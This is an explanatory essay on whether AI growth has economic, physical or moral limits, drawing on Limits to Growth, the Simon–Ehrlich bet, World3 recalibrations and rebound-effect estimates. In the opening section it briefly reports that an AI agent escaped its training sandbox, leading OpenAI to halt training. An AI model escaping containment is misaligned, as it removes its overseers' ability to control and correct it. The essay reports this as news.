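# Limits on AI development: the economic, physical and moral arguments and their critics

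## What does it mean to say that AI development has limits?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems that can do work that normally takes human intelligence, such as writing, reasoning and planning. Since about 2010, companies have put fast-growing amounts of money, chips and electricity into these systems, and the systems have become far more capable. Many people argue that this growth cannot or should not continue. Some doubt that AI will ever earn back what it costs. Others expect electricity, land or chips to run short. Still others argue that people must not build machines they cannot control, even if electricity is cheap.

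In the economic, physical and moral arguments alike, "limits" can refer to a law of physics, a late delivery of equipment or an Act of Congress, and each takes different evidence to establish. *Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, 2025), a review of the downsides of AI's growth, asks whether that growth "can and should continue". These are two questions, and a good answer to the first may tell us little about the second.

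### How developers build and run a model

A modern AI system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, computers process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust those numbers until the outputs improve. Running the model means using the finished numbers to answer someone. A single answer takes very little energy compared with training, but the total grows with each use. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that a small model called BLOOMz-7B would have to be used about 590 million times for running it to take as much energy as training it. A chatbot with 100 million monthly users would reach that number if each user asked six questions.

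Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Developers get it from thousands of specialised chips installed in data centres, the buildings that house, power and cool large computer systems. More compute generally gives a better model, with diminishing returns. Bhardwaj and colleagues quote an estimate that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-written programs that work from about 65% to 75%, and that a trillion-dollar model would reach just over 91%. On these figures, each tenfold rise in spending removes roughly a quarter of the remaining failures.

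Developers can improve models by using more compute or by getting more capability from the same amount of compute. The second approach is called improving algorithmic efficiency, and it depends on researchers finding better methods. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute used to train leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, while the smallest model able to solve a given hard problem has been halving in size every three months. A shortage of chips or electricity slows the growth of training compute directly, but it slows efficiency gains only indirectly, by limiting the compute researchers have to test their ideas.

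Arguments about electricity often confuse power with energy. Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy, measured in watt-hours, is the total it has used. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on 16,000 chips that each needed up to 1.7 kilowatts with cooling, or about 27 megawatts in total. Running at that power for a full day, the chips would use about 650 megawatt-hours of energy. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), an article in favour of legal limits on AI, confuses the two when it describes the largest data centre of 2010 as able to draw 0.1 gigawatts "of energy", since a gigawatt is a unit of power.

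Power and energy can grow at different rates. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a forecast that a training run in 2030 could be 5,000 times the scale of Llama's while needing only about 200 times the power. Chips would be four times as efficient, and a more efficient number format would halve the power again. The run would also last three times as long, which lowers the power it needs but not the total energy it uses. Power would therefore rise about 200-fold and energy about 625-fold. The increase in power matters to a developer waiting for a grid connection, but anyone counting emissions should look at the increase in energy.

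None of these constraints had stopped progress by December 2026. The strongest systems now work as agents, programs that carry a task through many steps without a person directing each one. By early 2026, models matched or beat the average person on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics, according to O'Neill and colleagues. Fortune (2026) reported that agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, do so much troubleshooting for researchers that several teams have stopped holding office hours for it, though people still set the research priorities. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) records further growth in capabilities between July and November, especially in agents. OpenAI did halt training of its most capable models in September, but according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, this was because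 an agent had escaped from its sandbox, a closed-off training environment, and not because of any shortage.

### Ceilings, bottlenecks and caps

A ceiling is a level that a quantity cannot pass, whatever anyone decides. Zhu and Zhu (2026) propose one for AI in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*. Computers turn the electricity they use into heat, and the laws of thermodynamics govern what can become of that heat. Zhu and Zhu argue that if computation keeps growing exponentially, those laws will constrain it in the coming decades more than data or capital will. They call this a "bottleneck", which shows how loosely people use these words, because investors and engineers can widen a bottleneck but can't change the laws of thermodynamics.

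A bottleneck here means a scarce input that slows growth for a time, but that people can increase or do without. Electricity is the standard example. Utilities have promised much of their existing output to other customers, and new power sources take years to build, so data centres have to wait for power. But AI companies are paying for new gas, nuclear and renewable supply, so some of the waiting will end.

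A cap is a maximum that people set by law, agreement or promise. Sanders and Casar proposed one in September 2026, in a US Congress bill that would forbid anyone to develop or deploy "artificial superintelligence". According to their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the term covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The cap would exist only if Congress passed the bill, and a later Congress could repeal it.

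Any of these limits can exist without binding, that is, without changing what developers do. Bhardwaj and colleagues list six barriers to AI growth: diminishing returns, exhausted data, weak returns on investment, energy shortages, accountability for environmental damage, and organised public resistance. In early 2025 they judged that the industry was responding to only three: diminishing returns, data and energy. They wrote that capital was "not yet scarce" and that rules on environmental and social harm hardly existed. Later evidence supports at least their judgement on capital. The Bank of England expects the large technology companies to more than double their AI-related bond issues in 2026, to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

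"Limit" is also commonly used to mean a warning line, which none of these definitions covers. Planetary boundaries, for example, are levels of pressure on the Earth beyond which environmental scientists say the risk of lasting damage grows. Humanity has already crossed seven of the nine, which would be impossible if they were ceilings. *Silicon Boundaries* (2026), a slide deck on the University of Oxford's sustainable finance site, applies the idea to AI, with thresholds past which AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits. Such a line does not slow development until a government or a company turns it into a cap.

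### Who argues from limits, and why

The arguments also differ by subject. Economic limits concern what AI can earn. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, told Axios in *The AI boom tests the limits of growth* that the boom could slow if investment keeps outrunning demand. Physical limits concern energy, land, water, chips and, ultimately, the laws of physics. Both kinds of argument consist mainly of predictions, which events can support or contradict. Acemoglu said he could not completely rule out the industry's reply that the next few years will be different.

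Moral limits are mainly demands, and most are based on human control, the ability of people to understand, direct and stop AI systems and to decide what they are used for. The distinction between demands and predictions is rough, since a demand for human control usually depends on a prediction that people would otherwise lose it, and some writers turn physical limits into demands. O'Neill and colleagues do this using post-growth economics, which prioritizes wellbeing within ecological limits over growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have also called for limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

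| Who argues | Family of limits | Mainly a prediction or a demand? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological economists, such as O'Neill and colleagues | Physical, with some economic and moral | Both | Turn the economy away from GDP growth as its goal |
| Investors and central banks, such as the Bank of England | Economic | Prediction | Avoid losses; keep the financial system stable |
| Religious leaders | Moral | Demand | Protect human dignity and keep people responsible for decisions |
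| Legislators, such as Sanders and Casar | Moral | Demand | Prevent superintelligence; put safety rules in place first |
| Frontier developers, such as OpenAI | Moral | Demand | Keep building AI while people stay in control |

These groups make odd allies. An investor who decides that AI will never be profitable can sell the shares, and doesn't need anyone to restrict AI development. Bhardwaj and colleagues even suspect some of the other groups of doing harm. They think talk of extreme risk feeds the hype, because it presents the technology as powerful and inevitable.

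### The argument, premise by premise

Most predictions of a slowdown share one skeleton, which the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* applied to the whole world economy:

1. AI growth needs a certain resource.
2. That resource is scarce, so supply will fall behind demand.
3. Nothing can replace the resource in time, and more efficient use cannot make up the gap.
4. So AI growth will slow.

Arguments that AI development has limits often use "growth" to mean one thing in the premises and another in the conclusion, so the conclusion does not follow even if the premises are true. Spending, compute and capability are different quantities, and if a shortage slows compute, capability can still grow through algorithmic efficiency. Anyone who argues that scarce electricity will stall capability has to show that better methods will not make up for the shortage of compute.

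Some writers argue from growth in general rather than from a particular resource. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the example of bacteria, which multiply until they reach the side of the dish, and concludes that "all exponential growth is constrained". I know of no exception in the physical world, but the principle can't be used to predict when AI growth will hit a limit or at what level.

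Bacteria in a dish eventually stop growing whether the dish is one centimetre or one kilometre wide, but the width determines how much they grow first. Likewise, knowing that AI development has limits is of little use for a forecast without an estimate of how far it can go before reaching them.

Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) offers Moore's law as a precedent. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, until engineers ran into physical limits on how very small components shed heat. But while Moore's law was faltering, training compute for AI was doubling every five to six months, because developers bought far more chips and ran them in parallel. Compute kept growing after the exponential that had fed it ended, which is what happens when the third premise fails.

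Data is a harder case. Models learn from text that people wrote, and developers have used up much of what is publicly available. They substitute synthetic data, which is text that models generate. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this a fix that fails, because models trained on the output of earlier models gradually reflect reality less well, an effect known as model collapse. Other researchers, whom they also cite, expect better-chosen data to be enough. Models have kept improving in the nearly two years since, so the shortage has not yet had the effect that the third premise requires, though this does not prove that synthetic data will keep working.

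### From "will slow" to "should be restricted"

Suppose the prediction is right. It still gives no reason to restrict anything, and on its own it points the other way, since nobody needs a law against something that is about to stop by itself. To reach a demand, the argument needs another premise:

5. Letting growth run until scarcity stops it would do serious harm, and a restriction would prevent more harm than it caused.
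6. So growth should be restricted.

The fifth premise is partly a value judgement, so measurements of energy supply cannot settle it. Assessing it means weighing damage to rivers, grids or jobs against the benefits that more AI would have brought, including medical advances that O'Neill and colleagues themselves think possible.

The step is easy to miss in practice. The *Steady State Economy Act*, a model law from an American group that campaigns against economic growth, opens with findings for Congress to adopt. One is that limits to growth are consistent with physics and biology. The next is that growth fundamentally conflicts with environmental protection. The case for the law depends on the second finding, because it names a harm, so a reader can accept the physics and still reject the law.

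O'Neill and colleagues' argument for restriction hardly relies on the slowdown. They expect AI capabilities to keep growing exponentially if past trends hold, and they doubt that efficiency will contain the damage because of the rebound effect, in which people use more of a resource when its use becomes more efficient. They propose a cap on total resource use. Axios reports that Google's electricity consumption rose by more than 140% between 2021 and 2025 while its efficiency improved. That fits their account, but it would also fit a company that was growing fast for other reasons. Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that the strength of the rebound varies and that researchers still have to establish it.

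The moral argument for limits need not depend on scarcity. Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence because of what it might do to people, and cheap electricity and healthy profits would only make it arrive sooner.

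## Where does the argument from limits come from, and how did its early forecasts fare?

The prediction that growth will run out of resources is much older than AI. Around 1800 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that population would outgrow the food supply and keep most people poor. The modern version dates from 1972, when a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put population, industry and resources into one computer model and ran it to 2100. Some of its forecasts are now old enough to check.

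### The world in a computer model

Meadows, Meadows and colleagues wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972) for the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials that first met in 1968 at the prompting of the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei. The Volkswagen Foundation paid for the work. The team used system dynamics, a method from the MIT professor Jay Forrester that represents a system as a set of quantities that raise or lower one another, often after a delay. Forrester had already built a prototype, World2, and described it in his 1971 book *World Dynamics*. The team's model, World3, has five main variables: population, food, industrial capital, non-renewable resources and pollution.

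Feedback loops connect them. A positive loop amplifies a change. For example, factories make machinery for more factories, so industrial capital grows exponentially, by a constant percentage each year. A negative loop counteracts a change. When population outgrows food, food per person falls, more people die and population drops back. As miners use up the best ores, extraction costs rise, so industry has to put more of its capital into extracting the same amount of metal and has less left for new factories. Because of delays, growth can overshoot the level that the supporting resources can sustain. For example, families may take a generation or two to adjust to new conditions, so population keeps rising after the conditions that supported it have gone.

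Meadows and colleagues used a formula to show how exponential growth in use shortens the time a fixed stock lasts. If known reserves would last *s* years at the current rate of use, and use grows at a yearly rate *r*, the reserves will last ln(*rs* + 1)/*r* years. Chromium reserves in 1970 would have lasted 420 years at constant use. With use growing by 2.6% a year, they would have lasted only 95 years, and reserves five times as large would have lasted 154.

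The formula in *The Limits to Growth* gave nine years until gold ran out, or 29 with five times the known reserves. Mines still produce gold more than fifty years later, because known reserves include only what companies have found and can extract at a profit, and companies keep finding more. Meadows and colleagues warned that real availability would depend on ore grades, prices and substitutes, so it is unfair to treat the gold figure as their forecast.

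For the "standard run", the team assumed no great change in human values or in how the world economy works, and a 250-year supply of resources at 1970 rates of use. Industry grows until extracting resources takes so much capital that too little is left to replace worn-out equipment. Industrial output then collapses, and so does farming, which depends on industry for fertiliser, pesticides and energy. Population rises for a while longer, then falls for lack of food and health care. When the team doubled the resources, growth lasted longer, but the extra industry produced enough pollution to cause a collapse anyway.

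People still argue about whether *The Limits to Growth* made a prediction. Meadows and colleagues wrote that their graphs were "not exact predictions" and that the timing of events in them was not meaningful. They compared the model to knowing that a ball thrown upwards will come down, without knowing when or where. But they also wrote that, without major change, population and industrial growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". That is a prediction with a deadline of about 2072, though its condition is vague enough that people can dispute whether it has been met.

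*The Limits to Growth* also forecast around 7 billion people by 2000 unless death rates rose sharply. The population that year was about 6.1 billion, and it reached 7 billion about eleven years late because birth rates fell faster than assumed.

### Data, substitution and technical progress

In 1973 William Nordhaus, an American economist who later won a Nobel prize, published the best-known attack, "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data", which was aimed at Forrester's World2. He complained that not one of the model's relationships or variables was "drawn from actual data or empirical studies". Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends the models, quotes this line in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018).

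In an interview with Oltmans in *On Growth* (1974), Nordhaus named three faults in Forrester's model. Forrester assumed that population growth rises with income, although almost every study found the opposite. He left out technical progress, although output per unit of input had risen by 1.5% to 3% a year for a century. He also left out prices, so nobody in the model economises or recycles as resources run down.

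The complaint about population mostly doesn't apply to World3. Nordhaus told Oltmans that both models shared the fault, but Meadows and colleagues plotted birth rates against national income and had their model reduce desired family size as income rose. The complaint is doubtful even for World2. According to Bardi, Forrester replied that Nordhaus had taken one equation and held everything else constant. When Forrester ran the complete model, birth rates fell as income rose, roughly as they do in the data.

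The points about technology and prices hold up better. Nordhaus (1992) returned to them in *Lethal Model 2*, when the team published a sequel, *Beyond the Limits*. He treated output as a product of labour, capital, land, natural resources and technology, and asked how easily producers can replace one input with another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below one and technical progress does not favour the scarce input, the slowest-growing input increasingly limits growth, until output can hardly grow faster than that input. This is the situation in *The Limits to Growth*.

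If the elasticity is one, the weight of each input stays constant. Nordhaus put the weight of natural resources at about 0.1, so using 1% less of them each year would directly reduce growth by only about 0.1 percentage points, far less than technical progress had been adding. Much of the dispute therefore depends on the elasticity, which economists can try to estimate and which may differ between copper and fresh water. Nordhaus also accepted that markets alone don't protect clean air or a stable climate, and he thought it reckless to dismiss ecological concerns because earlier alarms had been false.

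In *Models of Doom* (1973), a group at the University of Sussex added continuing technical progress to the MIT models. The group found that improvements of only one or two per cent a year in resource supply and pollution control could postpone the collapse indefinitely.

The chromium formula helps to explain why small yearly improvements matter. If industry needs 1% less chromium per unit of output each year, use grows by about 1.6% a year instead of 2.6%, and the reserves last 128 years instead of 95. With a 2% yearly improvement, they last 210 years. Above about 2.85%, use shrinks fast enough that the reserves never run out. Finding five times as much chromium adds only 59 years.

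Meadows and colleagues answered that progress costs money and gets harder. Between 1951 and 1966 the world raised food production by 34%, and to do so farmers increased their yearly spending on nitrate fertiliser by 146% and their use of pesticides by 300%. If each gain costs more than the last, nobody can count on steady progress of 2% a year. The same disagreement comes up over AI, where algorithmic efficiency has improved very quickly but nobody knows how long that will continue.

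### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

Julian Simon, another American economist, thought scarcity tends to correct itself. When a material becomes scarce its price rises, which gives people a reason to find more of it, use less or invent a substitute, and the price comes back down. He offered to bet $10,000 that the cost of raw materials "will not rise in the long run", according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025).

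The biologist Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb* (1968), bet against Simon in 1980, for a smaller sum. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the metals cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. All five became cheaper, tin and tungsten by more than 60%, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.

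The result depended a good deal on the starting date. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed the bet for all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008, and Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them. These periods overlap heavily, so they amount to only about ten separate decades. The result also depends on how prices are measured. Human Progress' *Luck or insight?* uses the hours a worker needs to earn the price of the metals, and on that measure Simon wins 54.2% of the time, partly because wages rose over the long run.

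The result of a ten-year bet mostly reflects recessions, wars and booms, so the longer record is better evidence, and it favours Simon. Our World in Data finds that real prices of the five metals have fluctuated around much the same level since 1900, while annual world output has grown 40-fold for copper and 250-fold for nickel. The result still depends on the end point, though. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* uses a different set of prices and finds that only copper and nickel were cheaper in 2024 than in 1900.

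The bet does not refute *The Limits to Growth*, although people often cite it as if it did. Meadows and colleagues at MIT ran a separate, more detailed model of chromium that included prices, substitutes and better mining technology. In it, the price stays low and flat for decades because better technology makes up for poorer ores, and only later rises steeply. Both Simon and Meadows's team could therefore have expected chromium to be cheap in 1990.

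### Checking the curves against the data

The 1992 sequel is easier to test because its baseline contains dates that have passed. Nordhaus reports that in this baseline, food production per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40% over the next three decades, while industrial production per person peaks around 2010. But food supply per person has risen since the 1980s, according to Our World in Data. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) report in *Recalibration of limits to growth* that industrial production had slowed by the early 2020s but showed no visible turning point.

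Other researchers have compared whole curves with the historical record. Graham Turner found in 2008 that thirty years of data fitted the standard run better than the other scenarios he tested, and he found the same in 2012 with forty years of data. But Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, used a later version of World3 and found that the closest scenarios were the one with doubled resources and one in which technology improves in every sector. Growth halts within about a decade in both, but only the doubled-resources scenario ends in a collapse, caused by pollution. Herrington adds that the differences between scenarios were rarely big and sometimes insignificant.

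Nebel and colleagues went further and changed the model to fit the data. They selected 35 of its parameters, such as how long factories last, and had a computer adjust them repeatedly to reduce the error over the past fifty years. They measured the error as the typical gap between model and data divided by the average of the data, so 0.02 means a typical miss of 2%. For industrial output, food, pollution, resources and services, they compared yearly rates of change instead of levels, which makes those errors look larger.

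| Error against the data | Standard run | Doubled resources | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Industrial output | 0.806 | 1.546 | 0.474 |
| Food per person | 1.059 | 0.991 | 1.108 |
| Pollution | 0.675 | 0.387 | 0.337 |
| Non-renewable resources | 0.703 | 0.873 | 0.757 |
| Human welfare | 0.089 | 0.112 | 0.178 |
| Weighted total | 0.332 | 0.347 | 0.272 |

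The recalibration cut the total error by 18%. The model still overshoots and collapses because of resource depletion, with the decline starting between 2024 and 2030. But population fits almost equally well in all three versions, so we can't use it to judge which is right. The error for human welfare is also twice as large as in the standard run.

Some of the fitted values are also hard to believe. The delay before persistent pollution takes effect rises from 20 years to more than 110. The share of working-age people in the labour force is 102%, which suggests that the fitting procedure adjusted some parameters to offset errors elsewhere in the model.

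World3's assumptions about resources and pollution determine which collapse the model produces. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) noted that researchers cannot easily check these assumptions against available data. Nobody knows how much of each non-renewable resource the Earth holds, so Nebel and colleagues used fossil fuel consumption to stand for all resource use, and the concentration of carbon dioxide to stand for all pollution.

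### Why a good fit says little about the turn

Meadows and colleagues explain exponential growth with a riddle about a water lily that doubles in size every day and covers a pond on day 30. On day 20 it covers about a thousandth of the pond. Someone who had measured the lily perfectly until then could calculate its growth rate but not the size of the pond. The same measurements would fit a pond ten times as large, or a lily that stops growing once it covers half the pond.

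World3 has the same problem. In the standard run, the world of 1970 still has about 95% of the resources it had in 1900, so the years the team could check reveal almost nothing about what happens when resources run short. Nebel and colleagues repeated their fitting from starting values of half, equal to and double the standard run's resources. The fitted stocks differed, but the total errors fell within a narrow range. The data therefore can't establish the size of the resource stock, which largely determines when the collapse comes.

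A good fit supports one forecast over another only if the two disagree about the period the data cover. We would expect fifty years of growth before a collapse in 2030, but also before a gentle levelling-off in 2080. The fit therefore gives some support to the model's account of how growth leads to more growth, but hardly any to its account of how growth ends. Nebel and colleagues largely accept this, writing that the model is valid only for the "rising edge" of the curves and that nobody should rely on its timing of the peak.

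Possible signs of a turn include a fall in human welfare starting in 2019 and a rise in the death rate in 2020. Those dates coincide with the Covid-19 pandemic, a kind of short-term shock that World3 cannot reproduce.

The same reasoning applies to critics of the standard run. The run peaks at about the present, so growth between 1972 and 2020 is not evidence for or against the collapse that follows. The failed dates in the 1992 sequel are stronger evidence against the model, because there its predictions differed from a forecast of continued growth.

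### Daly and Illich

In *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows and colleagues also urged the world to choose a stable "global equilibrium" that would meet everyone's basic needs. The American economist Herman Daly described what such an economy might look like. In his steady-state economy, population and the stock of physical goods stay constant, and people maintain them with as little throughput as possible, meaning the flow of materials and energy that enters the economy as resources and leaves as waste. In the 1970s Daly proposed that governments auction a fixed number of rights to extract resources, so that society sets the cap first and prices adjust to it. O'Neill and colleagues' proposal to cap total resource use belongs to this tradition.

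Choosing the level of a cap is difficult. *Beyond the Limits* suggested stabilising industrial output at $350 per person a year, which Nordhaus compared to living standards in Somalia or Chad. Dennis Meadows replied that the figure referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus converted that to about $1,900 of national income per person in 1990, still less than a tenth of the average in rich countries.

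Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, argued for limits that do not depend on scarcity. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) he counted schools, hospitals and road systems as tools, along with machines. He thought that a tool helps people up to a certain scale, and that beyond that scale people start to serve the tool. Cars, for instance, save time at first, but once towns spread out to suit them, people who would rather walk can no longer get where they need to go. Illich wanted citizens to limit the power of their tools through politics. He suggested limiting traffic to roughly the speed of a bicycle, and he held that clean and plentiful energy would not remove the need for a limit.

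## Does AI growth fit the pattern of overshoot and collapse?

Bhardwaj and colleagues apply the MIT team's way of thinking to AI. They borrow feedback loops and recurring patterns, called archetypes, from system dynamics. In one archetype, overshoot and collapse, a growing system damages the resources it depends on and then shrinks. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that AI could go this way. Unlike World3, their model has no equations, so the warning needs support from other people's measurements.

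### Six barriers from four perspectives

Bhardwaj and colleagues arrive at their six barriers by looking at AI growth from a technical, an economic, an ecological and a social perspective.

| Perspective | Barrier | Evidence as of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 1. Diminishing returns | Each increase in spending buys a smaller gain in performance |
| Technical | 2. No more data | Language datasets had been growing by about 66% a year, and public text was running out |
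| Economic | 3. Returns on investment | Some of the largest technology companies needed about $600 billion a year in revenue to break even on data centres, and were about $500 billion short |
| Ecological | 4. Energy shortage | Utilities had promised much of their power to others, and new sources take years |
| Ecological | 5. Accountability for environmental damage | Google's emissions rose by nearly 50% from 2019 to 2023 |
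| Social | 6. Organised resistance | Residents campaigned against data centres, and content moderators went to court |

A shortage of power slows AI growth whether or not anyone objects to AI. Accountability and resistance slow it only if people act, for example by passing a law or refusing planning permission. During a drought in Uruguay, Google planned a data centre that would use enough water to supply 55,000 people. Residents would bear the loss, but it would limit Google only if they could stop the project or make Google pay.

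### Reinforcing and balancing loops

Bhardwaj and colleagues connect these factors in causal loop diagrams. A plus sign on an arrow means that when one quantity rises, the next rises too, and a minus sign means that the next falls. A loop is reinforcing (the newer name for positive) if it has no minus signs or an even number of them, and balancing, or negative, if it has an odd number.

In the loop at the centre of the paper's main diagram, bigger models perform better, better performance attracts investment, and investment pays for bigger models. Every link in this loop is positive, so growth leads to more growth. The diagram also has a balancing loop, in which models become harder to scale as they get bigger because of diminishing returns.

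The main diagram has six reinforcing loops and only this one balancing loop. The other reinforcing loops involve hype, competition between companies and the building of hardware. Arrows also lead from AI growth to environmental damage and social harm, but none lead back, because Bhardwaj and colleagues think nobody yet holds companies to account for either.

The balancing loop is weaker than it looks. Diminishing returns make each improvement more expensive, but the size at which models stop growing depends on how much an improvement is worth to whoever pays for it.

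### Which pattern does AI follow?

In the simplest archetype, limits to growth, a reinforcing loop dominates at first, then a balancing loop gradually takes over and growth levels off in an S-shaped curve. For example, advertising brings a company more customers until its support staff can't cope, and then more advertising no longer raises sales.

In "fixes that fail", a quick solution relieves a problem but has side effects that bring it back. Bhardwaj and colleagues see this pattern in synthetic data, because some of it ends up on the web, where it mixes with human writing and makes good text harder to find. Wordfreq, which tracked how often people use different words, closed in late 2024 because AI-generated text had polluted its sources.

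"Shifting the burden" describes a quick solution that draws effort away from a more basic one. For AI, the quick solution is to add more power supply. Microsoft, for instance, signed a $10 billion deal for 10.5 gigawatts of renewable power by 2030. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that new supply makes the industry depend on still more supply and distracts it from frugal AI, meaning models that need few resources.

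It is debatable which of these solutions is the basic one. An engineer who expects plentiful solar and nuclear power could call new supply the basic solution and frugal models the stopgap. In another of their diagrams, greater efficiency leads to further growth, which is also a problem for frugal AI. They partly allow for this by suggesting a more radical frugality that starts by asking what is "good enough".

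Overshoot and collapse adds one effect to the limits to growth pattern: the system's activity reduces the resource that supports it. Overfishing is the standard example, since a fleet that catches too many fish leaves too few to breed. Bhardwaj and colleagues see two ways this could happen with AI, through training data and through ecosystems.

The ecological version of the argument is incomplete. For AI to collapse, its growth has to damage the environment, and that damage then has to make AI shrink. The paper's main diagram shows AI's emissions and resource use reducing the capacity of ecosystems, but no arrow leads from that capacity back to the size of models. If companies don't pay for the damage, a river could run dry while the data centre beside it buys water elsewhere and keeps growing. Such damage is a good reason to restrict AI, but it doesn't imply that AI will collapse.

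Training data fits the pattern better, because models can degrade the resource they depend on. As they fill the web with text, good human text becomes scarcer and later models get worse. Researchers have produced this effect, called model collapse, in experiments. But developers can keep their older collections of human text, and they depend less on the web than they did. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes how reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, learn by trying problems and being rewarded for success. In mathematics, a computer can check whether a proof is correct, so the model can produce its own training material without making itself worse.

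### Signs without sizes

If every 100 pages of synthetic text spoil 30 pages of human text, the developer ends up with 70 more usable pages, and the fix works. If they spoil 130, the developer ends up with 30 fewer, and the fix fails. Bhardwaj and colleagues' diagrams have the same arrows and signs in both cases. They contain no numbers for how strong each effect is or how long it takes, so they can't show which case we are in.

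For the same reason, nobody can use the diagrams to predict when AI growth will slow, at what level, or whether it will level off or crash. The diagrams give no values, so nobody can measure their error against data, as Nebel and colleagues did for World3.

The diagrams still offer a reason why companies spend so much on securing power and data while their emissions keep rising. A power shortage holds back growth, and emissions don't. Even without a forecast, the diagrams also suggest that a reformer should use a tax or a fine to create the missing arrow from damage back to growth.

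### The rebound effect in numbers

People usually respond to warnings about overshoot by pointing to gains in efficiency. The usual objection is that these gains encourage more use, a rebound effect that researchers have tried to measure. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal by making coal power cheap enough for new purposes. Economists call this the Jevons paradox.

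Suppose a data centre uses 100 megawatt-hours to answer a million questions, and engineers then halve the energy per question. The expected saving is 50 megawatt-hours. The rebound is the share of that saving lost to extra use.

| Questions after the improvement | Energy used (megawatt-hours) | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50 | 0% |
| 1.4 million | 70 | 40% |
| 2 million | 100 | 100% |
| 3 million | 150 | 200% |

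When the rebound effect exceeds 100%, which economists call backfire, total energy use ends up higher than before. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if an improvement cuts energy per unit by a share η, use has to grow by η/(1 − η) to cancel the saving. Use would have to grow by about 11% to cancel a 10% cut, and double to cancel a 50% cut.

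Some AI improvements have been far larger. Google's *Our approach to energy innovation and AI’s environmental footprint* reports that the energy used by a median text prompt to the Gemini apps fell 33-fold in twelve months. People would have to send more than 33 times as many such prompts before their total energy use rose. But the median describes only the middle prompt, so it doesn't show how much energy the longest and most demanding tasks use.

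Outside AI, economists often find a large rebound that stops short of backfire. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation in which every sector becomes 5% more efficient. The rebound is 30% in the short run, which leaves energy use 3.5% lower than before, and 50% in the long run, which leaves it 2.5% lower. A study of Spain put the long-run rebound at 87%.

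For AI, the best clue is how buyers respond to price. The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. If prices fall in proportion to the energy used per unit, an elasticity of one means extra use exactly cancels the energy saving. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates short-run elasticities just above one for language models and concludes there is limited scope for the Jevons paradox.

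An elasticity of one already means a rebound of 100%, in which extra use cancels the whole energy saving. With an elasticity of 1.1, a tenfold fall in price and energy per unit would raise use 12.6-fold and total energy by about a quarter, a small backfire. The calculation is rough, since energy is only part of the price. The elasticity would also be misleading if it mostly reflected customers switching between models, which adds nothing to total use.

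*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) on the OpenRouter service, finds that overall demand is fairly insensitive to price. But it finds that total use of some cheap, fast models rose sharply as their prices fell, because people used them for many more tasks. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites a similar case at Meta, where electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses. Backfire therefore seems possible for particular models and companies, but nobody has shown it for AI as a whole.

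The rebound from using AI elsewhere in the economy could be larger. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, gives the example of self-driving cars, which cut a vehicle's operating emissions by 21% on average but also make travel easier, which increases driving by an estimated 2% to 47%. Emissions would fall by about 19% at the low estimate and rise by about 16% at the high one, breaking even at about 27% more driving.

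He and colleagues attempt the same calculation for American commercial buildings, industry and transport. They estimate that AI at full adoption would reduce energy use in commercial buildings but raise it in industry and transport. The net increase would be about 630 terawatt-hours a year, more than three times what US data centres used in 2023, though their estimates range from about 150 to 1,200.

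The result depends heavily on the assumption that demand responds about four times as strongly in industry as in commercial buildings. He and colleagues draw on research on other technologies for this assumption because no estimates of AI's own rebound exist for these sectors. At the midpoints of their ranges, energy use in the parts of industry exposed to AI rises by about 31%. If industry responded as weakly as commercial buildings, that energy use would fall by about 5%.

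### Can AI grow while its resource use falls?

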